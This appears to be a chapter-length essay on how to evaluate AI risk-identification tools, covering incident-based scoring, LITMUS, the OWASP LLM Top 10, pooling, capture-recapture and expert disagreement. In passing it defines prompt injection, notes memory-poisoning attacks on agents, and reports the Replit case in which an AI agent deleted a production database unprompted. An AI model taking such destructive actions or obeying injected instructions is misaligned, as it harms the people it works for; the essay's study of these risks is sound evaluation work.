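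A model also loses marks for risks that were real but didn't materialise. The expert judged all of Llama 4 Maverick Turbo's scenarios plausible, but about 42 percent of them matched no incident. A project with 28 participants doesn't run long enough for most of its risks to occur. Some of the unmatched scenarios may have been poor guesses, and CrossConnect may have been lucky to avoid others.

Using a private incident log makes it unlikely that the models had read about the incidents in training, but scoring the scenarios still took judgement. The expert graded 173 scenarios again after three months and reached the same verdict on hits 98.8 percent of the time. This shows that the expert was consistent, but a second person might not agree. The criteria for unusable scenarios also seem uneven. In one example of a rejected scenario, an intruder gets in through the developer's home Wi-Fi, which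 the rubric treats as a general IT risk. Yet Morozumi and Hayashi praise a seemingly similar scenario, about malware on the developer's home PC, as specific to the system.

Their explanation is that the best models first break the system into parts and then look for risks in each, as an expert would. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They had reasoning logs for only eight of the models and inferred the approach of the other 15 from the scenarios, which they acknowledge could be circular. Llama 4 Maverick, which supposedly used the expert-like approach, had a lower hit rate (33.3 percent) than Claude Sonnet 4 (48.0 percent) and Mistral (46.7 percent), which supposedly started from a general framework.

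### Turning incidents into labelled cases

A single project gives an evaluator only a handful of incidents, but public databases have far more. Tirupathi and colleagues used 200 incidents from such databases to test LITMUS, their tool for checking whether a risk applies to a use. A language model rewrote each report as a short, generic description of the system, as if the incident had not yet happened. For instance, it rewrote the report on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day because it had posted racist tweets, as a description of a chatbot that learns from its conversations to give helpful answers.

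LITMUS turns a description and a risk into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in vehicle speech-command systems". It splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the system, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates whether the evidence supports it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS concludes that the risk applies.

LITMUS's F1 is 0.91 with ChatGPT's 120 "no-risk" pairs as the negatives, a moderate improvement on the 0.77 that answering "yes" every time would get. GPT-OSS-120B, answering without a search, did worse than LITMUS with the negative wording but slightly better with the positive wording. With the positive wording, it found 199 of the 200 risks and raised 32 false alarms.

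In this test 62.5 percent of the cases are positive, but someone who checked a new system against all 24 MIT categories would probably find that most of them didn't apply. Suppose that the test had ten times as many negatives, 1,200 instead of 120, and that each system wrongly flagged the same share of them as before. One pair in seven would then be positive, or between three and four categories out of 24. With the positive wording, LITMUS would still find 196 risks and miss 4, but its false alarms would rise from 33 to 330:

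- F1 = 2 × 196 / (2 × 196 + 330 + 4) = 0.54

The table gives the same calculation for the other results, along with accuracy recomputed from the published counts.

| Wording | System | Accuracy | F1 with 120 negatives | F1 with 1,200 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X is a risk" | LITMUS | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| "X is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| "X is not a risk" | LITMUS | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
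| "X is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Either | Always "risk" | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

LITMUS has the same published F1 with both wordings, but the negative wording produces a third as many false alarms, so with more negatives it would score far better than the other wording. Even these lower figures may be too high if the extra negatives are harder to reject than ChatGPT's.

Tirupathi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.94 for LITMUS with the negative wording, but their counts give (177 + 109) / 320 = 0.89. The precision is 0.94, so someone may have copied it into the accuracy column. With the correct figure, accuracy is almost the same for both wordings.

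Unlike the positive labels, which are based on records of real harm, the negative labels rest only on ChatGPT's judgment. One "no-risk" pair matches unfair discrimination with a system that decides who can get credit by applying fixed arithmetic to records of monetary flows. The label is doubtful, because a person's income and spending can reflect discrimination they have already faced, and a rule that uses nothing else can still put one group at a disadvantage. If LITMUS had flagged this risk, the evaluation would have counted a sensible answer as a false alarm.

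The two halves of the test are also written differently. The rewritten incidents describe a system's aims in broad, rather hopeful terms, while the ChatGPT examples tend to specify narrow functions and built-in safeguards. A system being tested could score well by detecting the safeguards, even if it is poor at assessing risk.

The American property company Zillow closed its Offers division because of inaccurate price predictions. The incident's recorded risk is a lack of capability or robustness, but LITMUS wrongly classified this risk as contradicted by the evidence. LITMUS was given only a description of a model that forecasts house prices, and its search found research reporting very accurate models of this kind. Some models predicting prices well doesn't mean that a particular company's model will. Rewriting the incident had also removed Zillow's name and what happened to its business,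 which were the strongest evidence for the recorded risk.

Tirupathi and colleagues also asked three experts to check 50 of LITMUS's intermediate results. The majority agreed with LITMUS on whether the risk scenario was consistent with the system's purpose in 49 of 50 cases. Excluding cases with no majority, they agreed on whether the retrieved text was relevant in 38 of 47, and on whether it supported or contradicted the claim in 42 of 49. The experts often disagreed with each other on this last question, with 27 of the 49 majorities split two to one. The researchers still needed experts to check the tool's reasoning, although a reference list made from incidents was supposed to avoid relying on expert opinion.

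The main benefit of LITMUS may be that readers can check its evidence, which F1 doesn't measure either. When the researchers examined 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only a third had the title of a real paper.

### Harms that never reach the record

An incident database contains harms that somebody noticed, recognised as harms and made public. People notice a deleted production database much faster than discrimination by the hiring tool, because a rejected applicant usually can't see how the software ranked anyone else. The discrimination could continue for years without anyone reporting it.

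Scoring only against past incidents can make the worse of two risk identification tools look better. Suppose that a hiring system has ten real risks and that four of them have led to public incidents. Tool A lists only those four. Tool B lists three of the four and five of the other six. Against the incident record, A has a recall of 1.00 and B has 0.75. Against all ten risks, A has a recall of 0.40 and B has 0.80.

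Recall on past incidents is a good estimate of recall on all risks only if the reported risks are about as easy to find as the rest. They are probably easier, because language models learn from the news articles and research papers written about widely reported harms.

Kumar and colleagues are unusually careful about what their registry can show. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates to get 487 records. Of these, 38 percent involve realised harm, but this share mostly reflects how the events became public. Of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 involve realised harm. Of the 285 records of responsible disclosures of vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, only 5 do. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share with realised harm would fall even if no agent became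 safer.

A few sources also have a large influence on the figures. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24 percent involve realised harm, but the figure rises to 40 percent without the ten websites that contributed the most. Kumar and colleagues point out that finding the same event in several places is not a reliable way to estimate how many events nobody disclosed. Aviation has had the same problem for much longer. NASA says the voluntary reports it collects from the industry can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

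The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks based largely on a vote among practitioners. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the vote with 6,639 incidents from public databases. After correcting for errors in how language models categorized the incidents, they found only weak agreement. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

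The biggest disagreements are more informative than the average. Experts ranked prompt injection as the most serious risk, but it came twelfth in the incident data. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers know about these attacks and defend against them, so fewer successful ones become public. If that is right, incident counts partly measure how well existing defences work. An evaluator who weighted risks by incident counts would give a tool little credit for warning the designer of a new system about prompt injection, even though the warning would be good advice.

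A risk can also be missing from the record because it is new. Experts ranked the poisoning of an agent's long-term memory fourth and attacks through the interfaces that connect agents to tools seventh, but both came sixteenth in the incident data because such systems haven't existed long enough to build up a public history. Misinformation ranked higher by incidents (second) than in the experts' vote (thirteenth), partly because one of the databases collects many news stories about deepfakes.

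Lambros and Wilson rightly don't treat the incidents as the truth. Voters may favour whatever they have read about recently, but the incident ranking has serious problems too. Of the incidents that the models assigned to the category for attacks on stored text embeddings, only about 13 percent belonged there. Another 2,394 incidents, more than a third of the total, fitted none of the categories, often because the harm came from AI other than a language model. Even when a harm clearly occurred, someone has to decide which risk it is an example of.

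Evidence-based tools can miss new kinds of harm, just as the incident record does. LITMUS gives the same verdict when evidence contradicts a risk as when there is too little evidence to tell, so a new kind of harm can be mistaken for one that the evidence contradicts. Tirupathi and colleagues see this with risks from interactions between AI agents, on which little research exists. They acknowledge that a risk that has never materialised may be the most important one to flag. A test built from past incidents can't contain such a risk, so it can't penalise LITMUS for missing it.

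Known flaws get around this problem to some extent, since an evaluator can plant a flaw that has never harmed anyone. But evaluators plant only the flaws they think of, and a vulnerable application may have others that its developers added by mistake. Incidents are useful for checking what a constructed test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on AI agents, and found that the benchmark covered only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces. All of InjecAgent's cases also require an attacker, while the registry includes 92 failures that happened without one. A safety tool could get a perfect score on InjecAgent without being tested on a case like the one at Replit, where the agent deleted the database with no attacker involved.

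## Judging risks one by one and estimating what was missed

Evaluators can score a tool against a list of risks drawn from expert labels, incident records or planted flaws, but every such list leaves out real risks. Some researchers therefore work without a list and judge whether each risk the tool reports is real, applies to the system being assessed, and would be useful to know about.

The best argument for this approach is that a complete list may not exist even in principle, because the number of risks depends on how finely someone divides them. "The hiring tool ranks some groups unfairly" is one risk, but an analyst could split it into separate risks for applicants with career breaks, foreign degrees or unusual names, and then split each of those by type of job. Nothing about the software determines where to stop. Calculating recall means dividing by the total number of risks, and that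 total depends partly on the analyst's writing style.

Tirupathi and colleagues argue that judgments about whether a risk is relevant to a use can't be checked against the world the way factual claims can. They therefore present LITMUS's verdicts as a trail of evidence that an auditor can check, not as correct labels.

Case-by-case judgement also suits the way engineers use these tools. Someone who asks for 50 scenarios wants ideas to work through, and the most valuable may be one that nobody had listed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a language model wrote 50 loss scenarios for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and for the ways in which losses could follow. Of these scenarios, 22 were linked to hazards that the paper classes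 as non-canonical, but the annotators judged all 22 correct and useful. An evaluator who accepted only the canonical hazards would have rejected 44 percent of the output.

### ChatGPT and the water heater

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses categories like its own. Diemert and Weber gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, a description of a simple water heater in which a controller switches a heating element on and off to keep the water at a set temperature. One danger is that the outgoing water exceeds 90 degrees Celsius. Two more complex versions added valves and a second feedback loop.

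They then asked 78 yes-or-no questions, one at a time. Each combined a command, a way in which the command could go wrong (such as coming too early or stopping too soon) and a dangerous event. The two researchers, both experienced users of STPA, put every word of the replies into one of three categories:

- Correct and useful: accurate text that helps an analyst decide whether the command is hazardous, including a credible reason.
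- Correct but not useful: accurate text that repeats something or doesn't bear on the question.
- Incorrect: false statements, invalid inferences or text that might mislead an analyst.

A single reply could contain all three kinds of text. Asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water too hot, ChatGPT correctly answered no, but then claimed that the valve doesn't affect the outgoing water's temperature, which is wrong because incoming water can cool the tank. It also pointed out that the water level would rise, which is true but irrelevant.

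| Version of the heater | Questions | Replies with something useful | Replies with something incorrect | Share of coded words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |
| All | 78 | 50 (64%) | 46 (59%) | 27% |

Diemert and Weber concluded that the method was feasible and moderately useful, but that quality fell as the system became more complex. That conclusion seems fair for the model they tested. Their coding agreement was high (a kappa of 0.89), though they measured it after discussing their codes and changing some of them.

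Several choices in the rubric affect the score. A passage counted as useful if one researcher considered it useful and the other considered it correct but not useful. ChatGPT often suggested safeguards, and the researchers coded these as not useful because the question was only about causes. An evaluator interested in mitigations would have coded them differently. Diemert and Weber suspect that their figures understate the benefit, because even wrong explanations made them think harder about the heater.

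The coding penalises ChatGPT for denying a danger that exists, since a wrong "no" counts as an incorrect statement, but it doesn't cover dangers outside the 78 questions. In preliminary trials, ChatGPT had volunteered other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. The researchers then added a sentence to the description saying there were no more dangerous events. This made the replies easier to grade but removed the chance for ChatGPT to find something the analysts had overlooked.

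### Plausible impacts and missing categories

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) gave four models a task closer to free listing. They first used GPT-3.5 to extract descriptions of AI technologies and the harms attributed to them from news articles published by 266 outlets in 30 countries. Each model then wrote one negative impact for each of 514 descriptions. The researchers used GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prompt alone, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Mistral-7B on about 32,000 examples from the same collection of news.

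Under the rubric, the evaluator first judges whether the text describes a negative impact. If it does, they judge whether it is a complete sentence, mentions more than one impact, and has enough detail. The evaluator also uses three-point scales to rate its relevance to the people involved, its relevance to what the technology does, and its plausibility, meaning how reasonable it is to conclude that the impact could happen.

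| Model | Very plausible | Very relevant to the technology's functions | Sufficiently detailed | Impact categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 75.3% | 20.8% | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 79.6% | 37.5% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 85.2% | 13.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 95.7% | 88.0% | 16.9% | 10 of 10 |

The percentages for the fine-tuned models exclude texts that didn't describe negative impacts, which made up 15 percent of GPT-3's output and 9 percent of Mistral-7B's. The paper doesn't report how many raters there were or how well they agreed.

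The plausibility ratings can't show which tool is better, because nearly every impact passed. Of the 1,934 negative impacts, none were classed as implausible and only 71 as "somewhat plausible", including the misuse of a brain implant for mind control. The scores for detail vary more, but they partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers limited GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct to one sentence of at most 25 tokens (words or pieces of words).

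The last column is more revealing. Software grouped the impacts in the news data into ten categories, and the researchers sorted the models' output into the same ten. GPT-4 wrote nothing about the safety of autonomous systems or the problems of AI-generated content. Given a description of driverless cars, it wrote about taxi and truck drivers losing their jobs, whereas the fine-tuned Mistral-7B wrote that the cars might cause more accidents. GPT-4's answer is plausible, and rating that sentence would not show that it had left out crashes.

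Each model could name only one impact per description, so the study measures what a model mentions first and doesn't show that GPT-4 was unaware of crashes. The two categories that GPT-4 missed were also rare in the news data, accounting for about 16 of the 514 test cases. The difference was larger for economic impacts, which made up a quarter of GPT-4's impacts but a tenth of those in the news. The fine-tuned models had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from the same kind of articles.

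The researchers could see the missing categories only by comparing with the news data, so they still needed a reference list, though a coarse one. They found that the news categories also omitted alienation and loss of agency, which other research on AI harms describes. A shorter paper on the same test set, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), explicitly rules out an exhaustive list of impacts as a goal. That is sensible for a brainstorming aid, but a company that has to show a regulator it has looked for the serious risks needs more complete coverage.

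### What more recent ratings measure

Most generated risks also pass review in newer studies. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) covers 138 uses of AI, and its annotators judged 93 percent of the generated risks and 95 percent of the mitigations correct. Agreement between annotators was low (an intraclass correlation of 0.25 for risks), although this statistic tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same verdict. If two tools scored 93 and 95 percent on such a rubric, I would not expect the difference to matter to anyone choosing between them.

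*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, uses a broader rubric with ten measures in three groups. Validity covers plausibility and connection to the job task. Utility covers usefulness, actionability, detail, complexity and specificity. Discovery covers originality, rarity and novelty. Workers rated scenarios on these measures, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356 scenarios.

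| Measure (out of 5) | Workers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The discovery ratings are useful because a list of obvious risks can score well on every other measure. The workers and the model also differed most on these ratings. One possible reason is that the model's training data contains far more writing about AI risks than most workers have read, so it rates few risks as new. Both ratings could be right for different readers, since a risk familiar to specialists may still be new to the person whose job it affects.

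Another option is to rate what people produce with the tool's help. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments using a version of the tool with either a language model or only a template. Privacy experts rated the assessments written with the language model higher in quality. Participants also used the generated descriptions to find risks they had overlooked. This design comes closer to measuring omissions, since experts can lower an assessment's rating for a missing risk, but only if they notice that it is missing.

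### Pooling the answers

The main objection to judging risks one by one is that it measures precision but not recall, so a tool that reports a single excellent risk gets a perfect score. To estimate recall without writing a list of risks in advance, evaluators can build a list from the answers of several tools or estimate statistically how many risks everyone missed.

Building a list from the answers is called pooling, a method from research on document search. No one can read millions of documents to find every relevant one. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, assessors read the highest-ranked documents from each participating system. The documents they judge relevant become the reference list, and scoring usually treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

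For risks, the evaluator would collect the lists from several models and people, merge the duplicates and judge each remaining item. The score is then:

- Relative recall = accepted risks that the system found / accepted risks that anyone in the pool found

Relative recall is higher than true recall whenever the whole pool has missed something. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, two set-ups of ThreMoLIA, the threat modelling tool built on GPT-5, covered 54 and 52 of the 63 known flaws in the VulnBank application, and 58 when merged. If those 58 were the pool, relative recall would be 54/58 = 0.93 and 52/58 = 0.90, while true recall on the known flaws is 54/63 = 0.86 and 52/63 = 0.83.

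The comparison between the two set-ups still holds because both scores have the same denominator. The first found 1.04 times as many flaws as the second, whether the total is 58, 63 or 200. Relative recall is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems that all contributed to the pool, as long as it isn't taken as the share of all risks found.

A pool is much less fair to a system that did not contribute to it. Suppose that a pool for the hiring tool contains 20 accepted risks, of which model A found 12. A new model, D, reports 15 risks, all of them real, but only 9 are in the pool. If the evaluator counts the other 6 as wrong, D has a precision of 0.60 and a relative recall of 9/20 = 0.45, well below A's 0.60. If someone judges the 6 new risks and adds them, the pool grows to 26. D's precision rises to 1.00 and its relative recall to 15/26 = 0.58, while A's relative recall falls to 12/26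 = 0.46. D found more real risks than A but scored lower at first because the pool lacked the 6 that the other models had missed.

Researchers in document search test for this bias by removing from the pool everything that only one system found, then scoring that system as if it were new. With a large and varied pool, the ranking of systems usually changes little. The bias is a greater concern when the pool is small or when a new system works differently from those that contributed to the pool. A pool of risks from three or four language models is small, and the models may well resemble each other. Evaluators can reduce the bias by judging every new system's unlisted risks and recalculating the old scores, although this takes more work than keeping the list fixed.

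Pooling also depends on judges who reject bad items. Suppose another model adds 80 generic but plausible risks to the pool of 20, and the judges accept them all. A's relative recall falls from 12/20 = 0.60 to 12/100 = 0.12, although its answer and the hiring tool's actual risks are unchanged. This is a realistic problem with rubrics that pass well over 90 percent of what models write. Judges need a stricter standard than plausibility, such as whether the risk is specific to this system and would change what its developers do.

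### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture is an attempt to estimate what the whole pool has missed. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check how many are marked. If half are, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

For risks, two searches take the place of the two catches. Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of risks they find, m the number that both find, and N the unknown total. The share of the second search's risks that the first also found, m/n2, serves as an estimate of the share of all risks that the first found, n1/N. Setting the two equal gives:

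- N = n1 × n2 / m

In the earlier example with two experts, one listed 10 risks for the hiring tool, the other listed 9, and 5 were on both lists. The estimate is 10 × 9 / 5 = 18 risks. Their merged list has 14, so about 4 are still missing. The model that found 7 of the 14 would have an estimated recall of 7/18 = 0.39 instead of 0.50.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The set of risks stays the same, so both searches must examine the same version of the system.
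- The searches are independent, meaning that finding a risk in one doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other.
- All the risks are equally easy to find, or at least the ones that are hard for one search are not also hard for the other.
- The evaluator correctly recognises which risks appear in both searches.
- Every risk counted is real.

The assumption about difficulty causes the most trouble. Suppose a system has 20 obvious risks, each with a 90 percent chance of being found in any search, and 10 obscure ones, each with a 10 percent chance. Two independent searches would each find about 19 risks, with about 16.3 in common. The estimated total is then 19 × 19 / 16.3, or about 22, and the two searches together have already found about 21.7. The evaluator would conclude that almost nothing is missing, even though the searches missed about 8 of the 30 risks.

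Software engineers have used the same method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a design or a program. It suits inspections well because reviewers can work separately and a defect usually has a definite location, which makes it easier to tell whether two reviewers found the same one. Even so, the estimates have tended to be too low, and they are unreliable with only two reviewers. More reviewers help, as do statistical models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Risks described in prose are harder to match than defects on a numbered line, so there is little reason to expect the method to work better for risks.

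### A check against known flaws

VulnBank allows a direct test of the formula, because its 63 known flaws provide a total to compare with. The two ThreMoLIA set-ups, which covered 54 and 52 of them, had 48 in common if the merged result simply combines their lists. The estimate is then:

- N = 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5

This estimate is only 7 percent below 63, but it badly understates how many flaws were missed, which is what the method is meant to measure. It implies that the two set-ups together missed half a flaw, when they missed five. The usual 95 percent interval also falls short of 63. Its upper limit is about 60, because the calculation assumes that the searches are independent. VulnBank may also contain flaws that its developers never documented, in which case the true shortfall is larger.

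The assumption fails here because the two set-ups tended to miss the same flaws. Of the 63 flaws, the first set-up missed 9 and the second missed 11. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 9 × 11 / 63 = 1.6 missed flaws in common. They had 5 in common, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The calculation leaves out these 5 because n1, n2 and m count only flaws that at least one set-up found. Flaws that both set-ups find easily also increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

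A shared blind spot is unsurprising because both set-ups used GPT-5, the same diagrams and the same threat frameworks. They differed mainly in how much project documentation they received. If GPT-5 tends to overlook a type of flaw, running it again with another document may not help. The researchers ran each configuration three times and combined the results, which reduces random variation between runs but doesn't correct a weakness that all the runs share.

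A search that works differently might give a better estimate, but a handful of flaws can change the result a lot. Microsoft's rule-based tool covered 35 of the 63 flaws, and the totals alone do not determine how many of those were among the 5 that ThreMoLIA missed. If the tool found none of the 5, combining it with the merged ThreMoLIA result gives an estimate of 58 × 35 / 35 = 58, which implies that nothing is missing. If it found 3, the estimate is 58 × 35 / 32 = 63.4, very close to the actual 63. If it found all 5, the estimate is 67.7.

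Dependence can also push the estimate too high. If one analyst looks only for privacy risks and another only for security risks, their lists will share few risks even if both are thorough. With 10 risks each and 1 in common, the formula gives an estimated total of 100. Dividing the work this way helps analysts find risks but makes the estimate of how many remain unreliable.

Matching errors also distort the result. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that combines findings from several models and that identified this problem as a hazard when used to analyse itself. If software compares only the wording, it may count equivalent findings twice or drop them, and so misstate how much the models agree. In the VulnBank example, failing to recognise 4 of the 48 shared flaws as shared would raise the estimate to 54 × 52 / 44 = 63.8. That is very close to the correct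 total only because two mistakes cancel out.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

When several models trained on similar text return nearly the same risks, they may have found every risk, or they may all be repeating the ones that people write about most. The overlap alone doesn't show which is true. People often infer from such agreement that the list is almost complete. Capture–recapture formalizes this inference and fails for the same reason.

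Agreement between judges has a similar weakness. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that generates attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker might take. A panel of language models scores the output, and the researchers compared its scores with those of a judge from a different model family. The scores differed by at most one level on 97.6 percent of the graded judgements. This is a lenient standard, especially if most scores are close together. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison would not detect blind spots common to both families, and they plan to have human experts make the final check. Even perfect agreement about the listed risks would not show whether any were missing from the list.

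A small demonstration from the security industry shows how agreement can overstate accuracy, although the task was classifying safeguards, not finding risks. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared three runs of a language model and one human expert on a set of 20 safeguards. Agreement among the four was very high (kappa 0.92), but much of it was agreement between runs of the same model. Kappa between the model and the expert was lower but still high, at 0.85. Voicu then independently derived labels for 11 of the safeguards from published cross-references between security frameworks, and the model matched only 7. She attributes the 4 disagreements to ambiguity in the cross-references, so they aren't necessarily the model's mistakes, but they show that repeated runs can agree closely on an answer that another reasonable method would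 not give.

To make the overlap between searches informative, an evaluator should make the searches as different as possible, for example by combining models from different developers with a rule-based tool, a recruiter and a former applicant. All of them should work separately on the same description, without dividing up the topics. As a further check, the evaluator can plant a few flaws beforehand and count how many are missed by every search. If the estimate still shows many missing risks, that is a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate from several similar models is a much weaker reason to stop.

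## Why experts disagree about what counts as a risk

Pooling, capture–recapture and case-by-case ratings all require someone to decide whether a reported risk is real. Experts often disagree about this, even when they have read the same system description. If they disagree because some of them are mistaken, an evaluator can look for better evidence and correct the reference list, but better evidence won't produce a single correct list if they disagree because they care about different things.

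Whether a risk applies can't be settled until someone specifies how the model will be used. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of hallucination, where a model makes up false statements. Hallucination may matter a great deal when a model summarises search results and not at all when it helps someone brainstorm for a story. Even for a specified use, "applies" could mean that a harm is possible, that it is likely enough to worry about, or that the company ought to do something about it.

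Two experts who disagree about a risk of the hiring tool could be disagreeing about any of these:

- Facts: whether the parser loses employment dates from two-column CVs.
- Likelihood: how often this will happen with real applicants.
- Severity: how bad it is for a suitable applicant to miss an interview.
- Whose harm matters: whether to count only applicants, or also recruiters who lose their jobs.
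- Category: whether low scores for foreign degrees are discrimination or a technical failure.
- Scope: whether the assessment covers only the software, or also the recruiter who reads the shortlist.

Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about facts and likelihood. It can only partly settle disagreements about severity, because researchers can find out what happens to rejected applicants, but no study can show how many missed interviews are as bad as one leaked medical record. Category and scope are often matters of convention, although choosing a narrow scope can be a way of deciding that some harms don't matter.

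### Correcting agreement for chance

The percentage of items on which experts agree can make their labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two experts each mark 80 of 100 possible risks as relevant, and they agree on 72 (66 relevant and 6 irrelevant). If each had picked 80 risks at random, both would have marked about 64 percent of the risks as relevant (0.8 × 0.8) and about 4 percent as irrelevant (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on about 68 percent by chance.

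Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts' agreement exceeds this level:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
- In this example, kappa = (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125

The experts agreed on 72 percent of the risks, but this is only an eighth of the possible improvement over chance, a kappa of about 0.13. If each expert had marked half of the risks as relevant, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.44.

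Kappa can also understate agreement. When nearly every risk on a list is relevant, a few disagreements are enough to bring it close to zero, even if both experts are careful. Tirupathi and colleagues found their experts' agreement on LITMUS's results satisfactory but imperfect. They measured it with AC1, which assumes less chance agreement than kappa when one answer is much more common. With two experts and two possible answers, AC1's chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items marked relevant. That is 0.32 here, which gives an AC1 of 0.59.

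An evaluator could therefore describe the experts' agreement on the same labels as poor or moderate, depending on the statistic. The counts are more useful than either statistic. Of the 34 risks that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only 6, so these experts agree much more often on what is relevant than on what isn't. This makes precision hard to measure, because measuring it requires knowing which reported risks to reject.

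### What evidence can settle

Public arguments about AI give some support to the view that most disagreement is factual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast and find where optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, 40 percent of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and only 11 percent values. On jobs, forecasts made up 48 percent and values 7 percent.

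About a third of the disagreements about AI and human relationships came from differences in values. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, interviewed separately, preferred real human interaction. His argument does not contradict her measurements, so a larger study of loneliness might not change his mind.

These were broad debates between public figures, so we can't infer from the percentages how experts would disagree about a hiring tool. The speakers also left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that people who disagree about risk have different values.

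Hospitals are a closer comparison because their staff assess a specific process and record what goes wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each one. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* examined teams that had done this for two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams listed no failures involving omitted doses, although these were the most common failures in the hospital trust's incident database. This looks like a plain mistake. The teams' scores for severity and probability were also much higher than those in the database and had no significant correlation with them. This is weaker evidence of error, because staff don't report every incident.

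Experts can also disagree because they are assessing different systems. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* compared ratings of a radiotherapy technique at two institutions and often traced the differences to how each institution operated. Averaging such ratings could produce a label that is wrong for both institutions, even if each team rated its own process correctly.

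Experts sometimes lack the information to judge how risky a use of AI is. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, experts couldn't assign a risk level to 14 uses because the descriptions lacked detail, while the language model classified all 14 as low risk. An evaluation that required experts to choose a level anyway would count differences between their guesses as disagreement.

Discussion can also help experts agree. For *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. Their scores for 17 of these differed by more than 5 points on severity, occurrence or detectability. They then met, agreed on final scores, removed two failures and added four. It is hard to know why they agreed. They may have shared useful information, or junior staff may have deferred to senior colleagues.

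### Where values come in

The best evidence that some disagreement comes from values is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). In this study, three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. They then rated language models' 360 answers to invented mental health questions, scoring each on eight factors.

Their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

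Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 out of 5 because they lacked an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the lenient one gave a 4.

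Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a disagreement about values, which averaging would only hide. That seems largely right, but a more specific rubric could have removed most of the disagreement on this factor by stating whether an answer needs an explicit reminder. The rubric's writer would then have made the value judgement instead of the psychiatrists. High agreement in other studies may likewise only mean that someone settled the difficult questions before labelling began. Whether an answer needs an explicit reminder is also partly a factual question, since researchers could test whether such reminders make people more likely to seek help.

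The study also had only three psychiatrists, so it is hard to separate professional philosophy from personal strictness. One psychiatrist's scores averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm factors, and this bunching may have lowered the correlation. The paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist thought the answers were unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

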